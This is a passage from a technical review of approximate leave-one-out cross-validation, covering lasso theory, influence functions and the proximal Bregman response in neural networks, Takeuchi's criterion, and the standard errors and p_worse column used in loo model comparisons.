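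With hundreds of coefficients, some are nearly always close to entering or leaving the model. The theory has to establish how many change status and how much these changes affect the predictions.

In *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I*, Bellec (2025) proves that ALO is accurate for normally distributed inputs without counting the changes. In this setting, a single correction factor shared by all observations already gives accurate left-out predictions, and Bellec proves that the individual ALO factors are all close to it. The result covers the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso, and the group lasso, which sets whole groups of coefficients to zero together. For the plain lasso with squared-error fitting, Bellec shows that ALO consistently estimates measures such as the mean absolute error if few enough of the true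 coefficients are nonzero.

The proof also shows that, with squared error and normal inputs, every leverage lies within about √(log n/n) of the average. The theorems therefore describe only data in which no observation has unusually influential inputs. Real data often contain a few observations with such inputs, and these are the ones for which an analyst most needs to know whether the approximation holds.

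Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out*, do count the changes. They prove that leaving out one observation changes the status of roughly √n coefficients at most, apart from logarithmic factors, where an earlier bound allowed n^(11/12). With 10,000 observations and constants ignored, that is 100 coefficients instead of about 4,600. They conclude that holding the active set fixed changes the average leave-one-out loss by at most a constant times

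$$\frac{(1+\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

By their calculation, a 2024 analysis by Auddy and colleagues gave a rate of about n^(−1/24), so halving the error would take nearly 17 million times as much data. An automated system built on Google's Gemini 4 model found the new proof, and the main theorem also has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean.

The theorem still assumes normal inputs, a penalty strength fixed in advance, groups of bounded size, and a ridge penalty that doesn't vanish as the data grow. It is more flexible about noise, and allows outcomes with tails so heavy that their fourth moment is infinite. It bounds the error from holding the active set fixed but not the error from the Newton step that follows, which matters for losses such as the logistic loss. The bound's rate is informative, but the bound is of little use as an error bar because it is the expression above,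 which is 0.70 at n = 1,000, times an unknown constant.

Bellec (2026), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II*, extends the guarantee to every penalty that is finite and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some ridge penalty. A general penalty may have corners in complicated places, so there was no obvious matrix to use in place of J⁻¹. Bellec constructs one from how the coefficients that minimise the penalty change when it is perturbed slightly, keeping only the directions in which that change is linear. For smooth penalties and the group lasso, this matrix reduces to those already in use. The expected error of the average score is at most a constant divided by √n, with no logarithmic factor, and this bound does include the Newton step. The inputs must again be normal, and the slope of the loss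 must be bounded, which allows logistic regression and robust losses but rules out squared error. This result also has a Lean proof.

### Exact and approximate leave-one-out for the lasso

For the lasso with squared error, exact leave-one-out can be fast enough that no approximation is needed. Burn (2025), in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, follows all n leave-one-out solutions as the penalty weakens, and updates each one when a variable enters or leaves it. On a data set with 71 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes, this took 3.4 seconds for the whole range of penalties.

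ALO saves substantial computing time on larger problems. With 1,600 observations and 1,600 variables, of which 50 had true effects, the exact method took 236 seconds and ALO took 0.16 seconds. The models they selected had the same relative prediction error, 0.113. Across all eight simulated settings, the two methods' relative errors differed by at most 0.002.

However, the two methods selected different models. In one setting with 800 observations and 1,600 variables, the lasso chosen by exact leave-one-out kept 59 variables on average, and the one chosen by ALO kept 33. In a smaller example with 200 observations and 100 variables, the best penalty settings differed by about 8%. The error curve is often so flat near its minimum that quite different penalties predict about equally well. ALO therefore seems safe for choosing a lasso that predicts well, but an analyst who wants to interpret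 the selected variables shouldn't rely much on either method's selection.

An accurate approximation also has the same weaknesses as leave-one-out, such as the misleadingly low pooled AUCs that Austin and colleagues found for penalised logistic regression.

### ALO compared with PSIS

ALO and PSIS both reuse one fit, and leverage affects both, but they fail in different circumstances. At a leverage of 0.9 in a linear model with known noise variance, PSIS would need about 10 billion draws for an error of 10%, while the ALO prediction is exact. ALO also has no Monte Carlo error. Its errors come from changes in the curvature or the active set between the full fit and the refit.

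The two methods also score different predictions, because PSIS averages over the uncertainty about the parameters while ALO uses a single set of them. In the linear model with σ = 1 and a leverage of 0.1, the average left-out log score is −1.472 for the Bayesian prediction and −1.474 for the single fit. At a leverage of 0.9, the scores are −2.57 and −5.92. The ALO score of an optimised model can therefore differ from the PSIS score of the same model fitted by Bayesian methods solely because the two treat parameter uncertainty differently.

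For a user, the most important difference is that most ALO methods have no per-observation warning comparable to k̂. Rahnama Rad and Maleki offer a partial one for the lasso. When some coefficients are exactly on the border of the active set, they compute the correction with and without those coefficients, which gives upper and lower limits for the formula. This doesn't detect coefficients that are only close to the border.

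A high value of ℓ″_i H_i is a reason to suspect that the correction is inaccurate, but the correction can be inaccurate even when the value is low. In the logistic regression with two yes outcomes out of ten, the value was only 0.1, yet the correction was 20% too small.

A second Newton step is a better check for smooth models. In that example, it lowers the log-odds by a further 0.131, which reveals the problem and brings the prediction within 0.007 of the exact refit. Each additional step needs a new factorisation for each observation checked, so it makes sense to check only those with the largest corrections or leverages. For the lasso, whose active set can change, it is more reliable to refit the model exactly without each of a few of those observations in turn.

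## Can leave-one-out be approximated for neural networks?

A correction computed from a single fit can sometimes track a neural network's average held-out loss. It is much less reliable for predicting the result of refitting without one particular example, partly because even two refits to identical data differ. Most networks learn their layers of weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of examples. A model trained this way violates most of the conditions required for ALO.

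### Why the Newton step breaks down

A network with only two weights shows the problem. Suppose that it predicts the product ab for every example, that the outcomes average 6, and that the loss is half the squared error. Every pair of weights with a product of 6 fits equally well, so there is no unique minimum. The second derivatives of the average loss at two points are

$$\begin{pmatrix}9&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}\ \text{at } a=2,\,b=3,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&-4\\-4&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{at } a=b=1 .$$

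The first point is a minimum, but its matrix is singular, so it has no inverse and the Newton step is undefined. Training might stop early at the second point, where the loss curves downwards as both weights grow together. A Newton step from there would shrink both weights, although the loss falls when they grow.

Large networks have the same problems in many more directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that their second-derivative matrix is typically singular or has negative curvature, so the classical formula is undefined. A refit can also end at a different minimum from the original fit, depending on its starting weights and the order of its batches.

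Stopping early also matters because the effect of an example can change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Early on, the example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, it made the predictions for sparrows worse. Retraining without "dog" showed the same reversal, so the sign of a leave-one-out effect can depend on when training stops.

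### Influence functions in a network

Koh and Liang applied influence functions to deep networks in 2017. Later versions usually make two changes to the matrix. They replace the second derivatives with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. They also add a small constant λ, called damping, to every diagonal entry. The estimated weights without example i are then

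$$\tilde\theta_{-i}=\hat\theta+\frac1n\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Here θ̂ stands for the trained weights, ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of example i's loss, I is the identity matrix, and G is an average over all n examples. For the two-weight network at a = b = 1, every entry of G is 1. G has curvature 2 in one direction and zero in the other, so any positive λ makes the inverse exist.

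Damping makes the estimate computable but also changes its value. With λ = 0.001, the estimated movement in a direction of curvature 0.0001 is one eleventh of the undamped movement. Directions that the data barely constrain therefore contribute little to the estimate, even though a refit might move furthest in them.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between this estimate and a refit to five sources:

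- A refit from random weights can reach a different minimum from one that continues from the trained weights.
- Damping holds the estimate close to the trained weights.
- If training stopped early, further training moves the weights even when no example is missing.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient.

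In their experiments on images, text and tables of measurements, the first three sources dominated, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the refit, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimises

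$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j\big(f_j(\theta),f_j(\hat\theta)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where f_j(θ) is the network's output for example j. The Bregman divergence D_j measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For half the squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs, whatever the label. The first term therefore penalises changes to the existing predictions, the second removes the pull of example i, and the third penalises changes to the weights.

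A small example shows how this differs from a refit. Suppose that a model estimates the mean of ten values that average 6. Gradient descent starts at 0 and stops halfway, at 3. One of the values is 15, so the other nine average 5. Without damping, removing the 15 has these effects:

| Procedure | Estimate of the mean |
|---|---|
| Original run, stopped halfway | 3.00 |
| Refit from 0, stopped halfway | 2.50 |
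| Training continued from 3 until it converges | 5.00 |
| PBRF | 1.67 |
| Influence function | 1.80 |

Continuing the training raises the estimate, even though the removed value was high, because most of the change comes from finishing the optimisation. The PBRF excludes that change and isolates the effect of removing the value. Bae and colleagues reasonably argue that this is more informative for someone who wants to know how an example affected a model. But cross-validation evaluates the whole training procedure, including its stopping rule, so its target is 2.50. The influence function is closer to the PBRF than to that target.

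The same pattern appeared when Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and correlated the estimated change in test loss with the change from each procedure:

| Network | Refit from the original starting weights | Training continued from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
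| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, unrelated quantities typically have correlations of about ±0.23 by chance, so the first two columns give little evidence of a consistent relationship. The last column is clearly different, although rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet. For penalized logistic regression, which does have a unique minimum, all five sources of error were small and the estimates agreed well with refits.

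Later research has adopted the PBRF as its target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets its estimates for language models as approximations to the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) measures errors against it when several examples are removed together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original formula. Good agreement with the PBRF shows that the computation works, but the result may still be a poor cross-validation score.

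### Noise from the random seed

Training the same network with a different random seed gives different predictions, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the batches. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a trained network as one draw from a distribution of possible networks. Removing a training example shifts that distribution, usually by much less than its spread.

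They demonstrated this on the Concrete data, where the task is to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements. Their network had three hidden layers of 128 units each. They removed single training examples, retrained with many seeds, and recorded the prediction for one fixed query. The correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 for averages over several hundred seeds.

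This many seeds are necessary because changing the seed can affect a prediction much more than removing an example does. Suppose a prediction varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1, while the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 0.1. Even perfect predictions of those effects would have a correlation of only 0.10 with the results of single refits. That correlation would rise to 0.71 with averages over 100 seeds and 0.89 with averages over 400. In the running example, 400 refits for each of 1,000 observations would take about 23 years.

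A near-zero correlation with single refits is therefore weak evidence against an approximation. The results of Bae and colleagues are also harder to interpret, because they compared single runs. Their refits began from the original starting weights, but small differences can still grow during training.

The predictions in the Concrete experiment came from unrolled differentiation, a more expensive method than influence functions. It follows the actual training run and records how each step would have changed if example i had slightly less weight. Let r_t be the accumulated effect on the weights after t steps. With learning rate η and batch size B, the update is

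$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\quad\text{if example } i \text{ is in the batch,}$$

where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives for the batch. If example i isn't in the batch, the last term disappears. This method accounts for early stopping because it ends when training does. However, every removed example needs its own vector r_t, as long as the list of weights, with an update at every step. Doing this for all 1,000 observations would take about as much computation as 1,000 training runs, so it offers little saving for leave-one-out.

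Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training continues, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows the loss to have many minima, but requires training to settle at one of them with steadily shrinking steps. On the Concrete data, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. These results support using influence functions for networks trained to convergence, but not for those stopped early.

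More accurate matrix computations can also help. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly refines the usual approximation to the inverse. Its predictions reached rank correlations of around 0.5 with actual retraining in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over networks trained with different seeds. For a convolutional network, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.6. The sources of error that Bae and colleagues found to be minor can therefore matter in some tests. But these correlations measure how well a method ranks the effects of removing whole subsets of the data, which are easier to detect than the effect of removing one example.

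### Which training examples mattered?

Many users of influence functions want to find the training examples behind a particular output. They need estimates for individual examples that are accurate enough to rank the right ones highest, but they don't need the total or, necessarily, the correct size of each estimate.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this use in GPT-2-type language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on data that included sentences with a chosen property, and another after removing every such sentence they could find. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly, then checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and a collection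 of facts, such as countries' capitals.

For each question, they ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct answer than a wrong one. With the best of three approximations, these shares of the top ten sentences had the target property:

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
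| Reflexives, such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, models trained on general text | up to 35% |
| Facts, models trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were more loosely related. For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. A standard keyword search did worse than influence functions on facts but better on reflexives, where every sentence it returned had the property.

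This is evidence that high influence scores usually point to relevant text. It is weak evidence about leave-one-out prediction, because the test never compares a sentence's score with the effect of removing that sentence alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled all gradients to the same length, which discards the size information needed to estimate a held-out loss. They used a single seed, and facts were hard to isolate, since filtering out the relevant sentences reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points.

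### Estimating only the total

A cross-validation score needs only the sum of the leave-one-out losses, and random errors matter much less for the sum than for a single loss. Suppose a new seed typically changes each held-out log score by 0.3 nats, and each fold has its own seed. The total over 1,000 observations then varies by about 9.5 nats, or less than 0.01 nats per observation. The sampling error of the total in the running example is larger, at 32 nats. For a single score, by contrast, it would take an average of about 900 runs to reduce the noise to the size of a 0.01-nat effect. But summing doesn't remove errors that have the same sign for every observation.

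*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives an estimate of the total from Bayesian updating. In simple Bayesian models, each observation adds a fixed contribution to the numbers that describe the posterior, so subtracting that contribution removes the observation. For a normal mean with known variance 1 and a flat prior, those numbers are the count and the sum. Ten values that average 6 have a count of 10 and a sum of 60. Removing a value of 15 leaves a count of 9 and a sum of 45, which give the correct mean of 5.

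Nickl and colleagues treat each training step of a network as an approximate update of this kind. For a classifier with two classes, let f_i be the log-odds that the network gives to example i, σ the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and y_i the label. The estimated log-odds without example i are

$$f_i+v_ie_i,\qquad e_i=\sigma(f_i)-y_i,\qquad v_i=\nabla f_i^\top S^{-1}\nabla f_i .$$

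The prediction error e_i measures how wrong the network is on example i. The prediction variance v_i measures how uncertain the output for that example is, using an estimate S of the curvature of the total loss. An example has a large effect when the network predicts it badly and the other examples do little to determine its output. The estimated leave-one-out loss is the sum of −log p(y_i | σ(f_i + v_ie_i)) over all examples.

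An example with label 1, a predicted probability of 0.3 and v_i = 1 has a training loss of 1.20 nats. Its error is −0.7, which lowers the log-odds from −0.85 to −1.55 and raises the loss to 1.74 nats. With a predicted probability of 0.8 and the same variance, the loss would rise only from 0.22 to 0.27 nats.

This is the infinitesimal jackknife, written in terms of error and variance. It leaves out the denominator of the Newton step, and including it would have raised the loss in the first example to 1.90 nats. The method's advantage is that some training algorithms already maintain an estimate of S, so calculating the score during training takes little extra computation.

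### How well it tracks held-out loss

Nickl and colleagues first compared the estimated and actual changes in the network's prediction for the removed example itself, which are the changes needed for leave-one-out. On three data sets, each with a different network, the estimates ranked the examples in roughly the same order as the actual changes. These changes are easier to detect than changes in the predictions for other examples, because removing an example normally moves its own prediction away from its label.

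They next varied the strength of a penalty on the squared weights and compared the estimated total with the loss on separate test data. The two curves matched almost perfectly. A stronger penalty makes the loss behave more like one with a unique minimum, and Bae and colleagues found that it reduced all five sources of error.

The accuracy of the estimate during training depended on the optimiser. With the improved Bayesian learning rule, an optimiser that keeps a mean and an uncertainty for every weight, the estimate followed the test loss closely. One of these tests used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. With SGD, the estimate was poor when it used only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. It improved with K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature by a product of two smaller matrices, but was still worse than with the Bayesian optimiser. Both SGD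 estimates got worse when the network overfitted.

The missing denominator may explain part of that deterioration. In linear regression, the first-order formula at most doubles a training residual, even at a leverage of 0.99, where the exact left-out residual is 100 times the training residual. An overfitted network has small errors on nearly all its training examples, so multiplying those errors by a variance can give an estimate that stays close to the training loss while the true held-out loss rises.

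### Takeuchi's information criterion

Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, estimates the average held-out loss without calculating a separate prediction for each example. Let g_i be the gradient of example i's loss and H the average matrix of second derivatives. To first order, leaving out example i increases its own loss by g_i^⊤H⁻¹g_i/n. Averaging these increases over the data gives

$$\text{average training loss}+\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C),\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_ig_i^\top ,$$

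where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. If the model is correct and has a unique best set of parameters, H and C agree for large n and the penalty becomes the number of parameters divided by n. Networks seldom meet these conditions.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that training changes the weights of very wide networks so little that they behave almost like linear models around their starting point. They call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The theory of linear models, with a unique solution and approximately normal errors, then becomes relevant again.

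They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 designs on four image data sets, and correlated the estimated penalty with the gap between training and test loss. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough indicator of the kernel regime. The correlation was generally high where this ratio was large. It was weak or absent for several small networks, and for one three-layer design it was negative even with exact matrices, so the approximations weren't the cause. The correlation was strong for networks without any nonlinear steps, even at small ratios, which suggests that near-linearity matters more than size.

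These results support using the criterion to rank similar networks, but not to estimate the loss. For ResNet-8, the exact second-derivative matrix would take about 200 terabytes of memory, so the larger experiments used only the diagonals or the lower bound tr(C)/tr(H). This bound can be far too low. If the diagonal entries are 4 and 1 for C, and 2 and 0.1 for H, the diagonal penalty is 4/2 + 1/0.1 = 12, but the bound is 5/2.1, or about 2.4. An error by the same factor for every network wouldn't affect a correlation, but it would make a cross-validation score badly wrong.

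Naganuma and colleagues also estimated the penalty from validation data, so their experiments still needed examples outside the training set. They left out two techniques that practitioners commonly use, batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the training images), because both can move a network away from the kernel regime. In one search over training settings for ResNet-8, the criterion kept the best candidate while ordinary validation loss kept the third best, but one search is too little evidence for a general advantage.

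### Bayesian networks with several modes

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, so one can apply PSIS to posterior draws. But the posterior often has several modes, separate regions of plausible weights with little probability between them, and an MCMC chain may never leave the region where it started. PSIS can only reweight existing draws, so k̂ can be acceptably low even when the missing region would change the estimate.

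Suppose that a posterior has two modes with equal probability. Nearly every draw in mode A gives y_i a likelihood of 0.9, and nearly every draw in mode B gives it 0.05. The exact leave-one-out density is

$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.9+0.5/0.05}=0.095 ,$$

so the log score is −2.36. Without y_i, mode B would have about 95% of the probability. If all the chains stay in mode A, every weight is nearly the same, k̂ is low, and PSIS gives log(0.9), or −0.11. The estimate is more than 2 nats too high for this one observation, and more draws from the same chains would not change it.

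Lee and colleagues use a decomposition that shows what such a sampler misses. They measure influence by the posterior covariance between two examples' losses. For an example's influence on itself, this becomes the variance of its log-likelihood, which is also the penalty in WAIC. With two modes of probability π_A and π_B, the variance is

$$\pi_A V_A+\pi_B V_B+\pi_A\pi_B(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2 ,$$

where V and μ are the variance and mean of the log-likelihood within each mode. In the example, the last term is 0.25 × 2.89², or about 2.1. Draws from mode A alone reveal only V_A, which is close to zero, so WAIC would miss the problem too.

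Missing a mode matters only if its predictions differ from those of the modes the sampler visits. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent arrangements of its weights, and the sampler needs to visit only one of them.

Running chains from several starting points can reveal such modes. Comparing each observation's mean log-likelihood between chains is more reliable than comparing the network's weights, which can differ just because units are swapped. However, pooling the chains doesn't solve the problem. If half the chains end in each mode but mode B has only 1% of the posterior probability, the correct log score in the example is −0.26, while the pooled draws still give −2.36. The largest importance weights would all come from mode B and be nearly equal, so k̂ could again look fine.

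If an analyst plans to predict with draws from mode A alone, the PSIS score describes a model confined to that mode. The score is a fair estimate only if the sampler would have found mode A without y_i. The analyst can test this by refitting without a few observations, starting the chains from new random points. If the refits give those observations much lower densities than PSIS does, the low k̂ values don't justify trusting the PSIS score.

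## How sure can one be that one model predicts better than another?

To compare two models on the same data, subtract their held-out log scores observation by observation, then work with the differences. Some observations are hard to predict for any sensible model, so much of the variation in the two sets of scores is shared and cancels. If d_i is the difference for observation i and d̄ is the average difference, the total and its estimated standard error are

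$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(D)=\sqrt n\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

The factor √n multiplies the standard deviation, where the formula for an average would divide by it, because D is a sum.

Suppose that 200 observations fall into five types of 40 each, with these log scores:

| Type | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
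| 2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −4.0 | −3.7 | −0.3 |

Model A's total is −400 with a standard error of 18.5, and model B's is −436 with a standard error of 17.6. If the two errors were independent, their combined standard error would be 25.6, and the lead of 36 nats would be 1.4 standard errors. The standard error computed from the differences is 6.2, so the lead is almost six standard errors.

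### Why one run gives no unbiased variance

The formula treats the n differences as independent, but they are dependent because each observation is also used to fit the models that predict the others. In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimate of the variance from a single run of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased in general. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, note that this result also applies to the difference between two models.

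For leave-one-out, the core of the argument is short. Let each difference have mean μ and variance σ², and let each pair have covariance γ. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\frac1n\,\sigma^2+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\gamma .$$

The natural way to build an estimate is to combine the squares of the differences, which average σ² + μ², with the products of pairs, which average γ + μ². The correct weights for σ² and γ are 1/n and (n−1)/n. Because these weights sum to one, the estimate is too large by μ² on average, and a single run offers no separate way to estimate μ².

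The usual formula avoids the μ² but underestimates the variance of the total by n²γ, so even a tiny positive covariance matters. For 1,000 differences, each with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and an average correlation of 0.001, the formula gives a standard error of about 32 nats, while the true value is 45.

Sivula and colleagues point out that unbiased estimates exist for particular models, and that a useful estimate doesn't have to be exactly unbiased. An estimate can be biased at every sample size and still approach the right value as the data grow.

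### When the intervals are valid

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove that the cross-validation error is approximately normal around its target under fairly mild conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one population, and the learner must be stable enough. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then covers the target in close to 95% of large data sets. They also give variance estimates that converge to the right value, including one for leave-one-out.

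The main condition limits how much the loss on a new observation can change when one training observation is replaced. This change excludes any change in the average loss over all new observations, so a replacement that raises the loss equally on all of them doesn't count. The average squared change must shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is now the variance of the loss between observations. For many learners it shrinks like 1/n², which is fast enough. The majority classifier on coin flips is too unstable to meet the condition. For a fixed number of folds, such as ten, a weaker condition is enough.

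These intervals estimate the average error of the K refits, which *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) distinguishes from the average error over all possible training sets. Both differ from the error of the final model. The score may carry no information about the final model's error, as Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani showed for linear regression.

In a comparison, the loss is the difference between the two models' losses, which makes the condition harder to meet. Two similar models have nearly equal losses on every observation, so σ² is small and so is the permitted change. If σ² shrinks like 1/n, a change of order 1/n² is no longer negligible. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025), the intervals were accurate for the error of a single lasso fit, but those for the difference in error between two fits with slightly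 different penalties covered the true difference far less often than they should. The coverage of a comparison can stay wrong however large the sample is.

### Similar models

Sivula and colleagues studied the same problem for Bayesian leave-one-out comparisons. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each of many settings, with 16 to 1,024 observations per data set, and fitted two linear regressions to each. The larger model had one extra input variable, whose true effect they varied from zero upwards. They compared the leave-one-out estimate of the difference in elpd between the two fitted models with the true difference, which they computed from 4,000 further simulated data sets.

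When the extra variable had no effect, the estimated and true differences were negatively correlated. A calculation for a large data set with known noise variance explains why. Let z be the estimated coefficient of the useless variable, divided by its standard error. Chance alone determines z, and a z far from zero improves the fit to this data set but worsens predictions for new data. Leave-one-out estimates the smaller model's advantage as about 1 − z²/2 nats, while the true advantage is about z²/2 nats. The estimated standard error of the difference is about |z|.

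| z | Smaller model's estimated lead | Estimated standard error | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −3.50 | 3.0 | 4.50 |

In the top row, the estimate is more than three standard errors from zero, although the two models predict almost equally well. In the bottom row, leave-one-out gives the larger model the better score just when its extra coefficient harms its predictions most.

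The error of the estimate is 1 − z², which averages zero but has a long negative tail. Its skewness is −2√2 (about −2.8), the limit that Sivula and colleagues derive for this case, and more data don't reduce it. The standard deviation of the error is 1.4 nats, twice that of the estimate itself, because the true difference also varies between data sets and moves in the opposite direction to the estimate. A standard error based on the pointwise differences doesn't account for this variation in the true difference.

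Leave-one-out gives the larger model the better score whenever z² exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of data sets, however large they are. Jun Shao showed in 1993, for squared error, that leave-one-out doesn't reliably find the smallest correct model even with unlimited data. This does limited practical harm, because the two models predict almost equally well. The larger model leads by more than 4 nats only when z² exceeds 10, which happens in about 0.16% of data sets.

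If the variable has a real effect, the problem fades as n grows, because the difference grows in proportion to n while its standard error grows with √n. With an effect half as large as the noise and 128 observations, the larger model's true advantage is about 14 nats, and the normal approximation worked well in the simulations. It also worked well at this setting when Sivula and colleagues changed the design in six ways, including count data, a hierarchical model, a smooth curve, and ten-fold cross-validation in place of leave-one-out. They also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the pointwise differences at random instead of assuming a normal distribution, and found no practical benefit.

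### Outliers and small samples

Misspecified models can also bias the leave-one-out difference. When Sivula and colleagues shifted one observation by 20 standard deviations, the estimated difference was too far from zero, too close to zero, or had the wrong sign, depending on the setting. A better variance estimate wouldn't solve this, because a narrower interval around a biased value would miss the true difference more often. Sivula and colleagues therefore recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them.

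With fewer than about 100 observations, the standard error tends to be too small even for well-specified models that differ clearly. If a leave-one-group-out comparison gives each group one joint score, the count to compare with 100 is probably the number of groups. A comparison on the 480 verbal-aggression answers from 20 people would then use 20 differences.

Based on these findings, Vehtari suggests treating a total difference below 4 nats as small, meaning that the models predict about equally well, and comparing a larger difference with its standard error. The standard error is fairly reliable if there are more than 100 observations and neither model is badly misspecified.

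The 4 nats are a total over all observations, so what they mean per observation depends on n. Over 100 observations, a 4-nat lead means the better model gives each outcome about 4% more probability or density on average, and over 10,000 observations only 0.04%. A lead can therefore be well above 4 nats, and many standard errors from zero, and still be of no use to the user. Vehtari recommends also comparing the models on a loss that matters in the application.

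### What p_worse means

The comparison function in loo lists the models in order of their scores and now also prints a column called p_worse. For each model below the top one, this column gives the probability that the model really predicts worse than the top model. The calculation assumes that the error is normal with the estimated standard error, so a model 1.64 standard errors behind gets 0.95.

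The top model is the one with the highest score on this data set, so p_worse never falls below 0.5. If two models are equally good and the normal approximation holds, the lower-scoring model gets a p_worse above 0.95 in 10% of data sets, since either model can score higher by chance.

A second new column, diag_diff, warns when there are fewer than 100 observations or when the difference is below 4 nats. If both apply, it shows only the warning about sample size. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* demonstrates this on data from 17 primate species. The models predict the energy content of milk from body mass and from the neocortex's share of the brain. The best model uses both variables:

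| Other models | Nats behind | Standard error | p_worse | p_worse with the standard error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass only | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Neither variable | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Neocortex only | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Doubling the standard error is a crude way to allow for the small sample, but it shows how much the probabilities depend on the standard error. The model with the smallest difference from the best model has the highest p_worse, because its predictions are the most similar to the best model's. The case study concludes that the models do not differ practically or statistically in predictive performance.

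The two variables may still have an effect, since the 95% posterior intervals for both coefficients exclude zero in the best model. Predictions for single species include a lot of noise that no model can remove, so comparing predictions is often a weaker test of an effect than checking the coefficient's posterior.

Neither warning in diag_diff covers misspecification. The same case study compares models of reaction times in 18 people with restricted sleep. With normal noise, a model that gives each person their own slope predicts better than one without these slopes by 14.7 nats, with a standard error of 9.3 and a p_worse of 0.94. Another column, diag_elpd, flagged a few high k̂ values. Refitting without those observations removed the warnings and barely changed the result, but separate checks of the predictions were needed to show that outliers had made the predictive distributions too wide.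 With Student-t noise, the difference grew to 45 nats and the standard error fell slightly to 8.6.

### The objection from near-identical models

In the Stan forum thread *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, a user objected that p_worse could be 1 for two models with essentially identical predictions. Both were the same kind of regression, one without an intercept and the other with an intercept and coefficients that sum to zero. The difference was 0.1 nats, the standard error rounded to 0.0, and p_worse was 1.00.

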